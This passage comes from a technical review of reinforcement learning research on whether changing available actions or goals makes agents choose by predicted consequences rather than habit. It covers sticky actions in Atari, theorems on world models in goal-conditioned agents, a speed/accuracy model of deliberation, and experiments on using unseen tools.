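Execution noise has a longer experimental record, mostly from the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets agents play dozens of Atari 2600 games. The console had no source of random numbers, so an agent that starts a game in the same position and presses the same buttons at the same moments gets the same result every time. It can therefore score well by memorizing a sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen.

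*The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) compared two kinds of agent on 61 games. Both were neural networks evolved over many generations. The memorizing agent evolved without noise. The other evolved with a random action on 0.5% of frames, or about one every three seconds at the console's 60 frames per second. The agent evolved with noise scored lower in games without noise but tolerated randomness better.

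The same 0.5% of random actions ruined the memorizing agent's scores. Randomly repeating an agent's last action hurt the memorizer just as much but had very little effect on the agent that had evolved with noise. Starting each game after a random wait also disrupted the memorizer, but it badly hurt the other agent too. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that random repeats were the best way to tell the two apart, though they ran each comparison only once per game.

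In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues made random repeats a standard, called sticky actions. At each time step, the game carries out the agent's new choice with probability 0.75 and repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. If a memorized sequence changes action ten times, the chance that all ten changes happen on time is about 6%. Unlike a completely random action, a repeat is unlikely to throw the player off a ledge in a game such as Q*bert, because the agent can stop pressing before the player reaches the edge.

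They tested sticky actions on the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit the lack of randomness, and on DQN, a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, once without noise and once with it. These are the average scores over the last 100 games of training:

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
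| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without noise, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, it lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score hardly changed.

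DQN is a model-free agent that chooses from cached values. The Brute is closer to a planner. It keeps a tree of every history of moves and screens it has experienced, records what followed each action, and calculates backwards to find the best continuation. It failed with sticky actions because exact histories rarely recur under noise, so its records no longer applied. DQN could cope because it responds to the last few frames, however the game reached them. In this experiment, execution noise favoured the agent with cached values over the one that kept an explicit record of consequences.

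Execution noise only changes the probabilities of what follows each action, so the result is another Markov decision process, which also has a best policy that is a fixed table of responses. (With sticky actions, the table also has to include the previous action.) Noise clearly encourages the agent to respond to its situation instead of replaying a sequence based only on the time, and that is a real improvement. But the agent can do this with a stored response to each screen, without ever predicting what will happen next.

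Sticky actions became common in later work. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turns them on by default. In its comparison of two algorithms, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but the stronger algorithm stayed ahead. MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, repeats the last action with probability 0.1. *β-DQN* (2025) explains that this is meant to stop agents from repeating fixed sequences. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes sticky actions as typical of the Atari benchmark, but turns them off in its own experiments to keep the games predictable.

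*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which sticky actions often failed to stop agents from memorizing particular mazes. An agent can learn which way to turn at each spot in a familiar maze, so if noise moves it to another spot, it has a memorized response for that one too.

More recent evidence comes from Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. All their agents had learned the original Atari games with sticky actions at the usual probability of 0.25. The researchers then tested them on altered versions that should be no harder for people. In one version of Freeway, for example, the cars that the player has to avoid stand still. More than 120 people practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried the altered ones, and their scores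 rose in 13 of 15 games. The agents' scores mostly fell. Even IMPALA, the standard agent that coped best with the changes, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15. Most of the algorithms dated from 2015 to 2018, so we can't infer from these losses how well the strongest current systems would do.

In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position reveals the ball's height. Agents learn to use the opponent's paddle as a guide, and they play worse when Blüml and colleagues make it stand still while the ball approaches, even though the ball is still visible. Sticky actions can't correct this, because they disturb the agent's own moves and leave the link between the opponent's paddle and the ball intact. The experimenters didn't test a matching group trained without sticky actions, so we can't tell from their results how much the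 noise helped. A planner whose world model relied on the opponent's paddle would make the same mistake, so the failure is stronger evidence that these agents rely on the wrong cue than that they act by habit.

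## The case that goals and costs matter more than actions

With two buttons and no light, an agent has to find out in each episode which button means Go, but Up gives a reward of 1 in every training episode. An agent that checks Up's reward before setting off therefore gets the same reward in training as one that has only learned to get to state 2. Suppose Up's reward now falls to 0 and a display shows the change. The second agent will still find the Go button and use it, because it has learned to adapt how it gets to state 2 but not to check whether it should go there.

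People who hold the third view conclude that changing the actions under a fixed reward gives an agent no practice at tracking what outcomes are worth, so a designer who wants the agent to get that practice should vary the reward instead. For example, Up could give 1 or 0 with equal odds, and a display at the start of each episode could show which. The best agent then goes only when Up gives 1, and it earns as much as an agent that checks whether Up is available when Up is missing from half of the episodes. On the third view, randomly removing Up works only because it changes which outcomes the agent can get.

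The view also holds that planning must be quick enough for the agent to use. Varied goals are supposed to teach the agent what its actions lead to, but it may not use that knowledge if working out consequences takes too long.

### What the 2025 theorem asks of an agent

The main support for the first part is a theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that the effects of actions can be recovered by varying the agent's goals. It covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal rather than a fixed reward, such as reaching a certain state on the next step or at any later time. A goal can also be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. Goals can offer alternatives too. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either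 repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare how likely each option is to succeed.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent enough at every goal up to some depth n, its policy determines an approximate probability for every transition in the environment, however the agent was built or trained. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. With a failure rate δ of 0.25, for example, it must achieve a goal with probability at least 0.6 if the best possible agent would achieve it with probability 0.8.

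### How an observer extracts a probability

Suppose Go now takes the agent to state 2 only with probability p, and otherwise leaves it in state 1. The true value of p is 0.7, but the observer doesn't know this.

The agent starts in state 2 with an either-or goal. It must first choose Up or Down, then try Go ten times, returning to state 1 after each success. It achieves the goal if it chose Up and more than r of the ten attempts work, or if it chose Down and at most r of them work. Up and Down both lead to state 1, so choosing between them amounts to predicting whether Go will work more than r times.

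The observer repeats the question for every r from 0 to 10. At r = 6, Up is the better bet and wins with probability 0.65. At r = 7, Down is better and wins with probability 0.62. A perfect agent therefore switches from Up to Down between r = 6 and r = 7, which it would do only if p were between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, it switches between r = 69 and r = 70, so p must be between about 0.694 and 0.704. The observer can infer p more precisely from deeper goals because even a small mistake about p would then make the agent bet wrong for some r.

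An imperfect agent may bet wrongly when the two options are almost equally likely, which blurs the switch. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate of p is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, this limit is 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the limit is 0.07 at depth 901. So even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information about its environment if its success rate on very long goals is a fixed fraction of the best possible rate.

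Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Nayebi (2026) later proved in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a low average failure rate over goals of this kind is enough, including for agents that choose partly at random.

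It is unrealistic to assume that an agent is competent at every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent without memory can't keep its failure rate under any fixed limit below 1 as goals get deeper. They therefore check one transition at a time, using goals whose highest possible chance of success depends only on that transition. An agent might pass this check for Go but fail it for a transition that its usual goals never involve. This supports a narrower version of the third view, in which varied goals teach an agent only about the consequences that matter for those goals.

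### Why one-step goals are not enough

A myopic agent pursues only goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. It should choose Go to be in state 2 on the next step and Stay to remain in state 1. Both choices are right whether Go works 70% of the time or 7%. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at such goals but has no competence at deeper ones, no procedure can use its policy to narrow down the transition probabilities at all. The agent needs only a stored response for each goal in each state. A designer who varies goals must therefore include goals that take several steps and make the agent weigh one route against another.

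In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) compare what an agent needs when the effects of its actions change with what it needs when its goals change. Their agent isn't told which version of the environment it is in, much like the agent with two buttons and no light. They prove that if two versions require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between the versions when it reaches that state. But the memory might contain only which button to press. To recover transition probabilities from it, they also have to assume that it contains enough to estimate action values for many additional goals, each of which tests a prediction about the next state.

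Of these theorems, this one best fits the third view. It proves that the information needed for varied goals is enough to recover a model, but doesn't settle whether some other kind of training would also work.

### The 2026 extension to randomness and hidden states

The original theorem covers agents that see the whole state and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions but requires the agent's failure rate to be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for its first move would achieve each either-or goal at least half as often as the best agent, yet we could learn nothing about p from its bets.

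Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. The observer can ask whether the agent would rather aim for ten successes in a row with Go or a certain number of failures in a row. When p is 0.7, ten successes have a probability of 0.028, two failures 0.09 and three failures 0.027. A perfect agent therefore chooses two failures over ten successes, and ten successes over three failures. From these two choices, the observer can already tell that p is between about 0.698 and 0.755.

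The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first move, the agent can do as well as possible by acting at random. The goals have no deadline, so random moves will eventually bring it to state 1 and make it try Go as often as necessary. It needs to know p only to choose its first move. Cifuentes points out that the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If they referred to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing would not need to know its environment. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

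An agent that makes one well-informed bet and then moves at random is hardly planning. The extension makes it harder for an agent to be capable without having information about its environment, but it also shows how little the agent's later behaviour needs to depend on that information. Richens and colleagues likewise say they have proved that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

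### When deliberation is worth the time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, propose an account of when animals use what they know. They assume that an animal has a fast habit system and a slow planner. The habit system stores a score for each action and how uncertain that score is. The planner can find an action's true value, but the animal earns no reward while the planner runs.

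Finding the true value helps only if it changes the choice. The formula for the benefit comes from Dearden, Friedman and Russell, in *Bayesian Q-learning*, who used it to decide when a program should try unfamiliar actions. Call the highest stored score m₁ and the second highest m₂. If an action's true value turns out to be x, the gain from learning this is:

- m₂ − x, if the action had the highest score and x is below m₂
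- x − m₁, if it was any other action and x is above m₁
- 0 in all other cases

The average of this gain over all the values that x might have is the value of perfect information, or VPI. Keramati and colleagues propose that the animal deliberates about an action when

VPI > R × τ

where R is the average reward it has been earning per second and τ is the number of seconds that deliberation takes.

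Suppose lever X has a score of 5 and lever Y a score of 4. Early in training, each lever's true value is equally likely to be 2 below its score, equal to it or 2 above it. Learning Y's true value helps only if that value is 6, in which case the animal switches from X to Y and gains 1. The value of perfect information (VPI) for Y is therefore a third of 1, or 0.33. The VPI for X is also 0.33, because the animal would switch to Y and gain 1 if X were worth only 3. If the animal earns 0.5 units of reward per second and deliberation takes 0.2 seconds, it forgoes 0.10 units by deliberating. That is less than 0.33, so it deliberates.

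| Scores of X and Y | Possible error in each score | VPI of each lever | Cost | What controls the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and 4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | Planner |
| 5 and 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | Habit |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.10 | Planner |

With practice, the possible error in each lever's estimated value shrinks to 0.5. X is then worth at least 4.5 and Y at most 4.5, so learning more about either lever could not change the choice, and the animal stops deliberating. It will now fail a devaluation test for X's food.

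When both levers have a score of 5, even a small error could lead the animal to choose the worse one, so deliberation is still worthwhile. It would stop being worthwhile if practice removed all uncertainty, but Keramati and colleagues assume that the habit system gradually forgets old experience and never becomes completely certain. If the animal earned 1 per second instead of 0.5, it would forgo 0.20 in reward by deliberating, and the choice between equal levers would also become a habit.

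In their simulation of a single lever, the planner still controlled behavior after 40 training trials, and pressing fell as soon as the food lost its value. After 240 trials, pressing no longer fell immediately. With two levers of equal value, the simulated animal remained sensitive to devaluation even after 240 trials, which matches an experiment with rats. Their model also predicts that when two levers are available and one is clearly better, pressing the better one will become a habit, but this was still untested in 2011. An earlier model by Daw and colleagues, which gives control to whichever system is more certain, predicts that the animal will keep planning in that case.

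Some human evidence also suggests that the effort of planning matters. *Curious Meta-Controller* (2019) describes work by Kool and colleagues in which people planned less when planning offered little additional reward, even though they had an accurate model of the task and extra time to respond. So knowing the consequences of an action and having time to think about them may not be enough to make people plan.

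The rule also makes sense for agents other than animals. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, find that a decision maker moving between possible rewards often does best to delay its choice, especially when the options are hard to tell apart and waiting has little downside. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) applies a similar trade-off to AI agents that use tools. But neither result shows that ordinary training produces an agent that follows such a rule. A plain Q-learner has no planner, so it can't plan even when planning would help.

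The account also makes the generous assumption that the planner's estimates are perfect from the start. In *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards*, Boedecker, Lampe and Riedmiller (2013) note that these estimates are imperfect early in learning, though the planner needs fewer observations than the habit system to make sensible choices. Behaviour that fits the rule also needn't come from competing systems. The model in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) produces both habit-like and planning-like choices without direct competition between two systems.

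### How the other two views reply

Supporters of changing actions can also use the cost rule. With two buttons and no light, the stored scores for A and B stay close together, so knowing what each button does remains useful. Keramati and colleagues simulated a task in which the correct responses were reversed without warning, and deliberation increased again once the habit system's scores had become uncertain. By the same reasoning, redrawing the available actions at every step should not keep an agent deliberating, because the scores settle into a clear ranking. Under the cost rule, some ways of changing actions therefore encourage deliberation more than others, and goals have no special role.

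Richens and colleagues offer a second reply, observing that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose each state records whether it is raining and whether the lawn is wet. To pursue goals, an agent needs to know the odds of each combination on the next step. It needs to know whether the rain wets the lawn or the wet lawn brings the rain only if it must also cope when someone dries the lawn. Randomizing an agent's actions doesn't supply changes of that kind, so the first reply is stronger.

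Sceptics answer that a goal is just one more part of the situation. A Q-learner can keep separate scores for each reading of the display, as it could for the light, and will then pass a devaluation test that uses the same display. In a harder test, the display would show that Up gives 0 and Down gives 1. Going would be worthwhile again, but an agent that had learned "go if Up gives 1" would stay. Sceptics can also say that an agent can easily count as containing a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term remains ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model.

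The theorem by Richens and colleagues can't rule out stored responses, and neither could the 2024 theorem on causal models. The proof uses only a small set of goals, and an agent could have memorized the right bets for them. The usual defence is that no table could hold a response for every possible goal, since the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes points out, but the agent would need responses only for the goals used in the proof. The third view is better supported as a claim about behaviour. An agent that reads the current reward and changes its choice is responding to what the outcome is now worth, even if it does so by looking up a response. Changing actions under a fixed reward never requires this.

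### What each view predicts

The predictions below assume that the agent can find out about each change, that the particular rewards and button arrangements in the test did not occur in training, and that new actions come with a description. They also assume that the agent can plan with little effort. If planning takes a lot of effort, the third view predicts habits wherever one action has been clearly best. The predictions conflict most directly on devaluation after training with changing actions and a fixed goal.

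| Training | Test | If changing actions forces reasoning from outcomes | If it only produces better habits | If goals and costs matter more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed actions, fixed goal | Devaluation | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed actions, fixed goal | Relabelled actions | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fixed actions, fixed goal | New actions | Chooses by resemblance to old actions | Chooses by resemblance | Chooses by resemblance |
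| Changing actions, fixed goal | Devaluation | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Changing actions, fixed goal | Relabelled actions | Passes | Passes only close to training | Passes, but only for the trained goal |
| Changing actions, fixed goal | New actions | Uses the description | Chooses by resemblance | Uses the description, but only for the trained goal |
| Fixed actions, changing goals | Devaluation | No firm prediction | Passes only close to training | Passes |
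| Fixed actions, changing goals | Relabelled actions | Fails | Fails | Passes once it has learned the new effects |
| Fixed actions, changing goals | New actions | Chooses by resemblance | Chooses by resemblance | Uses the description |
| Changing actions, changing goals | Devaluation | Passes | Passes only close to training | Passes |
| Changing actions, changing goals | Relabelled actions | Passes | Passes only close to training | Passes |
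| Changing actions, changing goals | New actions | Uses the description | Chooses by resemblance | Uses the description |

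## Do trained agents choose well among actions they have never seen?

Sceptics predict that an agent trained with random availability will choose new actions by their resemblance to old ones, while people who hold the other two views predict that it will use a description of each action. Researchers have tested agents on new actions several times since 2020, usually describing each action with recordings of its effects. The agents often choose well, and random availability in training helps them. But they do best with new actions similar to the ones they trained with, and the experiments never changed what an outcome was worth.

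### Choosing by distance and choosing by score

Agents that have to handle new actions use action embeddings. Suppose an agent uses tools to move a ball, and each tool's embedding has two numbers, which give how far right and how high the tool sends the ball. A ramp has the embedding (3, 1), a trampoline (0, 4) and a cannon (8, 5). Real embeddings are longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

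An agent can use embeddings by outputting a point, such as (7, 4), and taking the closest available tool, which here is the cannon. If the cannon is missing, the agent takes the ramp, which is 5 away, rather than the trampoline, which is 7 away. That would be a mistake if a high wall were in the way, because only the trampoline could get the ball over it.

The other way is to score each available tool using its embedding and the current state. An agent that does this can learn that height matters most when there is a wall.

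In 2015, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues developed a method for very large action sets. As *Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) explains, the agent outputs a point, looks up several of the nearest actions in a table and takes the one with the highest Q-value. The designer had to supply the embeddings that give each action its position.

*Learning Action Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for the agent to learn the embeddings itself. One network maps the states before and after an action to an embedding, and a second network predicts from the embedding alone which action the agent took. Training the two together, without rewards, gives similar embeddings to actions that change the state in similar ways. A separate policy then learns from reward which point to output, and the second network turns that point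 into an action. When one action earns reward, the policy also becomes more likely to choose similar actions.

These embeddings capture only one kind of consequence, changes of state. In the two-state environment, Up and Down both lead from state 2 to state 1, so the method could not distinguish them, even though only Up earns a reward.

This method also assumes a fixed action set. Chandak and colleagues extended the idea in 2020 to sets that grow, but Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) note in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent still needs some more training whenever new actions arrive. They aimed for an agent that could use new actions without further training.

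### The 2020 experiments with unseen tools

Jain, Szot and Lim used four environments. In each, they trained the agent on about half of the actions, used about a quarter to adjust settings and decide which version of the trained agent to keep, and kept the remaining quarter for the final test.

| Environment | All actions | Available in each episode | Source of the embeddings | Task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
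| Grid World | 1,024 movement skills, each of five steps | 50 | Recordings of the skill on an empty grid | Get past a wall of lava to a goal |
| Recommender System | 10,000 products | 500 | Supplied by the simulator | Get simulated users to click |
| CREATE | 2,111 tools | 50 | Recordings of a test ball meeting the tool | Guide a ball to a goal |
| Shape Stacking | 810 shapes | 20 | Pictures of the shape from many angles | Build a tall, stable tower |

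CREATE is a physics puzzle in which the agent places ramps, trampolines, cannons, fans and other tools while objects are moving. Before training, a script launches a test ball at every tool, varying the angle, position and speed, and records 1,024 short paths per tool. A network called an encoder condenses all of a tool's recordings into an embedding of 128 numbers.

The researchers train the encoder together with a decoder, which has to reconstruct each path from the ball's starting state, the tool's embedding and a code for the individual recording. Because the same embedding has to help with all 1,024 paths, it comes to represent what they have in common, which is how the tool deflects a ball. The encoder learns nothing about the puzzles or their rewards. The researchers then feed a new tool's recordings to the trained encoder to get an embedding in the same format.

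A second network, the scorer, takes the game screen and one tool's embedding and produces a score u. The agent chooses tool i with probability

e^(uᵢ) / (sum of e^(uⱼ) over all available tools j)

If three tools have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent chooses them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If we add a new tool with a score of 3, it gets 64%, and the others drop to 24%, 9% and 3%. The old tools' scores and order stay the same.

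The scorer learns from reward in the puzzles, and each episode offers a random subset of the training tools. The scorer also gets a small bonus for spreading its choices over many tools.

All the tools available during testing were new to the agent. Jain and colleagues compared their agent with three alternatives on six tasks, averaging over 5,000 episodes, and their agent did best on every task. One alternative had a simpler encoder that processed each recording separately and averaged the results. Another produced a point and chose the tool nearest to it, which worked poorly even with the training tools.

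The third alternative best shows whether agents choose by resemblance. It learned to use a fixed set of tools and, at test, replaced its preferred tool with the new one whose embedding was closest. It did well in training but poorly with new tools, so simple resemblance between embeddings can't explain the main agent's success. The scorer had learned which features of a tool matter on which screens.

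### What random availability contributed

Jain and colleagues also trained an agent that could choose from all the training actions in every episode. In all the environments, it scored higher in training than the agent given random subsets, but did worse with new actions.

This result is the most direct evidence in these experiments that random availability changes how an agent chooses. Both agents had the same embeddings, and so the same information about what each new tool does, but the agent trained with random availability used that information better, as the first view predicts.

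But Jain and colleagues' explanation relies on varied experience and doesn't involve reasoning from outcomes. An agent that always has every tool can settle on a few favourites and get most of its experience with those, which leaves its scores for other embeddings unreliable. In CREATE, each episode offers 50 tools drawn from about 1,050, so any particular favourite is missing from about 95% of episodes. The agent therefore has to use many different tools, and the scorer learns from a much wider range of embeddings. Jain and colleagues compare this to preventing overfitting in ordinary machine learning, where training on more varied examples improves a model's guesses about new ones. Sceptics would say the agent has learned a habit that covers more cases.

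The comparison also changed two things at once for the agent trained with the whole set of tools. At test, it was given new tools and, for the first time, small random sets. Some of its losses may come from the small sets. Testing it on small sets of familiar tools would show how much they contribute.

### How similar the new actions have to be

In CREATE, Jain and colleagues varied how much the new tools differed from the training tools. They increased the minimum difference in angle, the minimum distance between embeddings, and the share of new tools. Success declined gradually in each case.

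For these three comparisons, the encoder had trained on recordings of all the tools, including the test tools, so the test tools were new only to the scorer. This suggests that the decline came mainly from the scorer, which had information about what the unfamiliar tools do but used it less well as their embeddings moved away from those it had learned to score. The decline is what we would expect from learned responses to features, but it doesn't prove that the scorer works by habit, because a planner might also make worse predictions about unfamiliar tools.

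A harder test gave the agent whole classes of tools that were missing from training. The agent trained with ramps, trampolines, balls, see-saws, cannons and buckets, then had to use triangles, levers, fans, conveyor belts and funnels. It had reasonable success on three tasks, though the drop from training was larger than before. In Shape Stacking, an agent trained with domes, spheres, arches and a few other classes did poorly with cubes, cones and cylinders. Jain and colleagues suggest that this was because it had seen too few classes.

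The descriptions may also help explain why agents did better with new classes in CREATE than in Shape Stacking. In CREATE, the recordings show what a tool does to a ball, while in Shape Stacking the agent sees pictures of the shapes and has to learn from experience how looks relate to stability. If an agent can use information about effects, the recordings should help it more with new classes. But the two environments differ in many other ways, and nobody ran CREATE with pictures of the tools alone.

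When the trained agent failed in Shape Stacking, it sometimes began with a tall but unstable shape such as a pyramid. An agent that predicted its next few moves would see that little can rest on a pyramid. In CREATE, the trained agent sometimes put a tool in the wrong place or mistook the direction of a conveyor belt.

The agent's success with new tools is still useful in practice. For one set of new tools in CREATE, an agent trained from scratch needed about 3 million steps to match the main agent's immediate performance. An ordinary agent that had already learned the task with other tools needed more than 1 million. The main agent's own training took 60 million steps, so it saves steps overall only if there are many new sets of tools. When Jain and colleagues let the main agent continue learning with the new tools, it improved quickly.

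### Choosing a nail only if there is a hammer

The scorer looks at one tool at a time, so a tool's score can't depend on which others are available. The agent therefore has a fixed ranking of all possible tools on each screen, including ones it has never seen. Boutilier and colleagues' theorem shows that a fixed ranking is enough when the environment redraws the set of available tools at every step. Here the set lasts for a whole episode, so a fixed ranking can fail, as it did with Go and Up.

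*Know Your Action Set* (Jain, Kosaka and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. In its example, an agent hanging a picture should start with a nail if there is a hammer and use an adhesive hook if there isn't. The paper's agent, AGILE, compares each available action with all the others before scoring it. A network gives each pair of actions an attention weight and mixes information from the most relevant actions into each action's embedding. The scorer then receives the mixed embedding, the state and a summary of the whole set, so it can give the nail a high score only when a hammer is available.

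One of their test environments has almost the same structure as the choice between Go and Up. The agent has to cross a grid with two rivers of lava, one orange and one pink. It dies if it enters lava, unless it uses the digging skill for that colour on the next step. In each episode it gets two of four special skills, and two of the four are the digging skills. The lava is a shortcut that is safe only if the right digging skill will be available one step later.

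AGILE takes different routes depending on its skills. The project page, *Learning Action Relations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), compares it with an agent that ignores the other actions and learns a worse solution. It also reports that AGILE's attention "ensures dig-skill is available before entering Lava". The first view predicts this behaviour when the action set is random but fixed for the episode, since the agent decides whether to enter the lava based on what it will be able to do afterwards.

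However, choosing two skills out of four gives only six possible sets, so an agent could learn a separate route for each. A version of CREATE with many more combinations is a better test. Some of its tools work only when they touch an activator; for example, a cannon needs fire and a fan needs electricity. AGILE also did better there than agents that score each tool separately, and its attention linked tools with their activators.

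This still falls short of working out from a description that fire sets off cannons. The embeddings of ordinary tools come from recordings of what they do, but an activator's embedding is a list of zeros with a single 1, which identifies the activator without indicating what it does. AGILE must have learned from reward that cannons are worth choosing when fire is available, and it would have no basis for using a new activator. It had learned a rule about pairs of tools, which is more flexible than a fixed ranking but can still be a stored response.

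### Fewer recordings and shuffled actuators

Later experiments show how much these agents depend on good embeddings. Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, gave agents in CREATE only five, seven or nine recordings per tool. They put the number in the 2020 experiments at 45, although the 2020 paper gives 1,024. These are the shares of test episodes in which the ball reached the goal, with all tools new:

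| Task | 2020 method, 5 recordings | New method, 5 recordings | 2020 method, 9 recordings | New method, 9 recordings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | 3% | 23% | 5% | 21% |
| Navigate | 2% | 13% | 0% | 16% |
| Obstacle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The 2020 method almost never succeeded with so few recordings. It also had trouble learning the task with the tools it was trained on, so the low scores don't come only from the tools being new.

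The new method improves the encoder by comparing recordings and training it to identify the tool each came from. But the largest gain came from a change to the scorer's training. For every available tool, Alchihabi and colleagues add an artificial embedding, made by blending the tool's embedding with that of another randomly chosen tool. The tool's chance of being chosen then depends on the scores of both embeddings. On the Push task with five recordings, the ball reached the goal in 23% of episodes with the blends and 7% without them.

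Blending trains the scorer on points between the real embeddings, so its scores vary more smoothly and it is less likely to misjudge a new tool that falls between them. Random availability may help in a similar way. The artificial embeddings add no information about what any tool does, since a blend of a cannon and a ramp doesn't correspond to a real tool and the agent never sees one in action. If agents chose among new tools by predicting outcomes, it would be surprising for blends to make so much difference.

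Hoppe and colleagues tested embeddings that carry even less information. In one of their mazes, the agent moves by switching on actuators that each push it in a certain direction. At every step it makes four selections, each from five numbered actuators, and an actuator's embedding is its number. Their method outputs a point, samples some of the combinations around it and picks the one with the highest Q-value. In the orderly version of the maze, neighbouring actuators have neighbouring numbers, while in the irregular version the numbering is random.

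After training, they changed the actuators without letting the agent learn any more. These are the median rewards of their method, where −4.95 means that the agent didn't reach the goal within 100 steps:

| Change after training | Orderly maze | Irregular maze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.58 | 9.50 |
| Two more actuators | 8.28 | −4.95 |
| Four more actuators | −4.48 | −4.95 |
| Eight more actuators | −4.95 | −4.95 |
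| Actuators shuffled | −4.95 | −4.95 |

The agent coped with two extra actuators only in the orderly maze, where actions with similar numbers still produce similar pushes. A rival method that also searches near a point failed in both mazes with the extra actuators. Every method failed in both mazes when the actuators were shuffled. Changing only the order in which the agent lists its four selections did no harm, presumably because the same actuators still switch on.

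The shuffled maze shows that success with the two extra actuators depended on the numbering. The agents were using the fact that similar numbers had similar effects, and once that was no longer true they had no other basis for choosing. This doesn't show that they act by habit, because they had no way to find out about the shuffle, and even a perfect planner would have pressed the wrong actuators.

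An agent without a useful description of a new action could instead try it and see what happens, but this takes time. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) describes an exploration robot that was first meant to learn about unfamiliar actions this way. The plan was dropped because every action immediately changes which actions are available next, which leaves no time for experiments. The robot represents its actions by their positions on the map instead.

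### Outcome information without current value

Agents in CREATE pick tools they have never handled by using embeddings made from recordings of what the tools do. If a conveyor belt began to run the other way and the researchers made new recordings, its embedding and score would change. The agent could then choose differently without relearning. In this respect it does better than a Q-learner with a table, and it meets the first half of the definition of consequence-based choice.

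The scorer has no input for the other half, what the outcome is worth now. Its weights store what it learned in training about which kinds of deflection earned reward on which screens. The agent also has a decoder that can reconstruct a ball's path, but it doesn't use the decoder when choosing. It decides where to put a tool without taking into account which tool it has picked. When Jain and colleagues supplied that information in 2020, success rates hardly changed.

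The agent in CREATE can adjust to new effects if it gets new recordings, but probably not to new rewards. This is roughly the reverse of an agent that uses the successor representation, which adjusts at once to new rewards but not to new transitions.

If the recordings of two tools were swapped, an agent that predicts outcomes would change its choice, and so would one that has a habit of choosing tools with certain features, so the swap wouldn't show which reading is right. Outcome devaluation could distinguish the two agents, because it changes the worth of the outcomes while the recordings stay accurate.

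For example, a puzzle could have goals on the left and right, with only the left one giving a reward during training. A copy of the trained agent then watches balls arrive at both goals, without placing any tools, and learns that only the right one now gives a reward. With learning switched off, the original and the copy choose among new tools, whose recordings show some sending balls to the left and others to the right. The copy should now prefer tools that send balls to the right if it chooses by consequences, but should keep choosing like the original if it has only learned to favour certain features.

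The 2020 agent would almost certainly fail, because its scores for tools change only when it uses them, and it uses none while it watches. A better candidate would be an agent that can use its decoder, or some other model, to predict where the ball will go. To test the effect of random availability, the experimenter would train two groups of such agents, one with random sets of tools and one with the full set, and compare how many in each group switch to the right.

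Jain, Szot and Lim didn't run a test like this, and neither did Alchihabi and colleagues or Hoppe and colleagues. The 2019 benchmark *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* could be a starting point. It adapts a classic experiment on animal tool use to measure how well learning agents generalize. An experimenter could add a phase in which the reward that agents use the tools to get loses its value.

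## Do trained agents work out what relabelled actions do?

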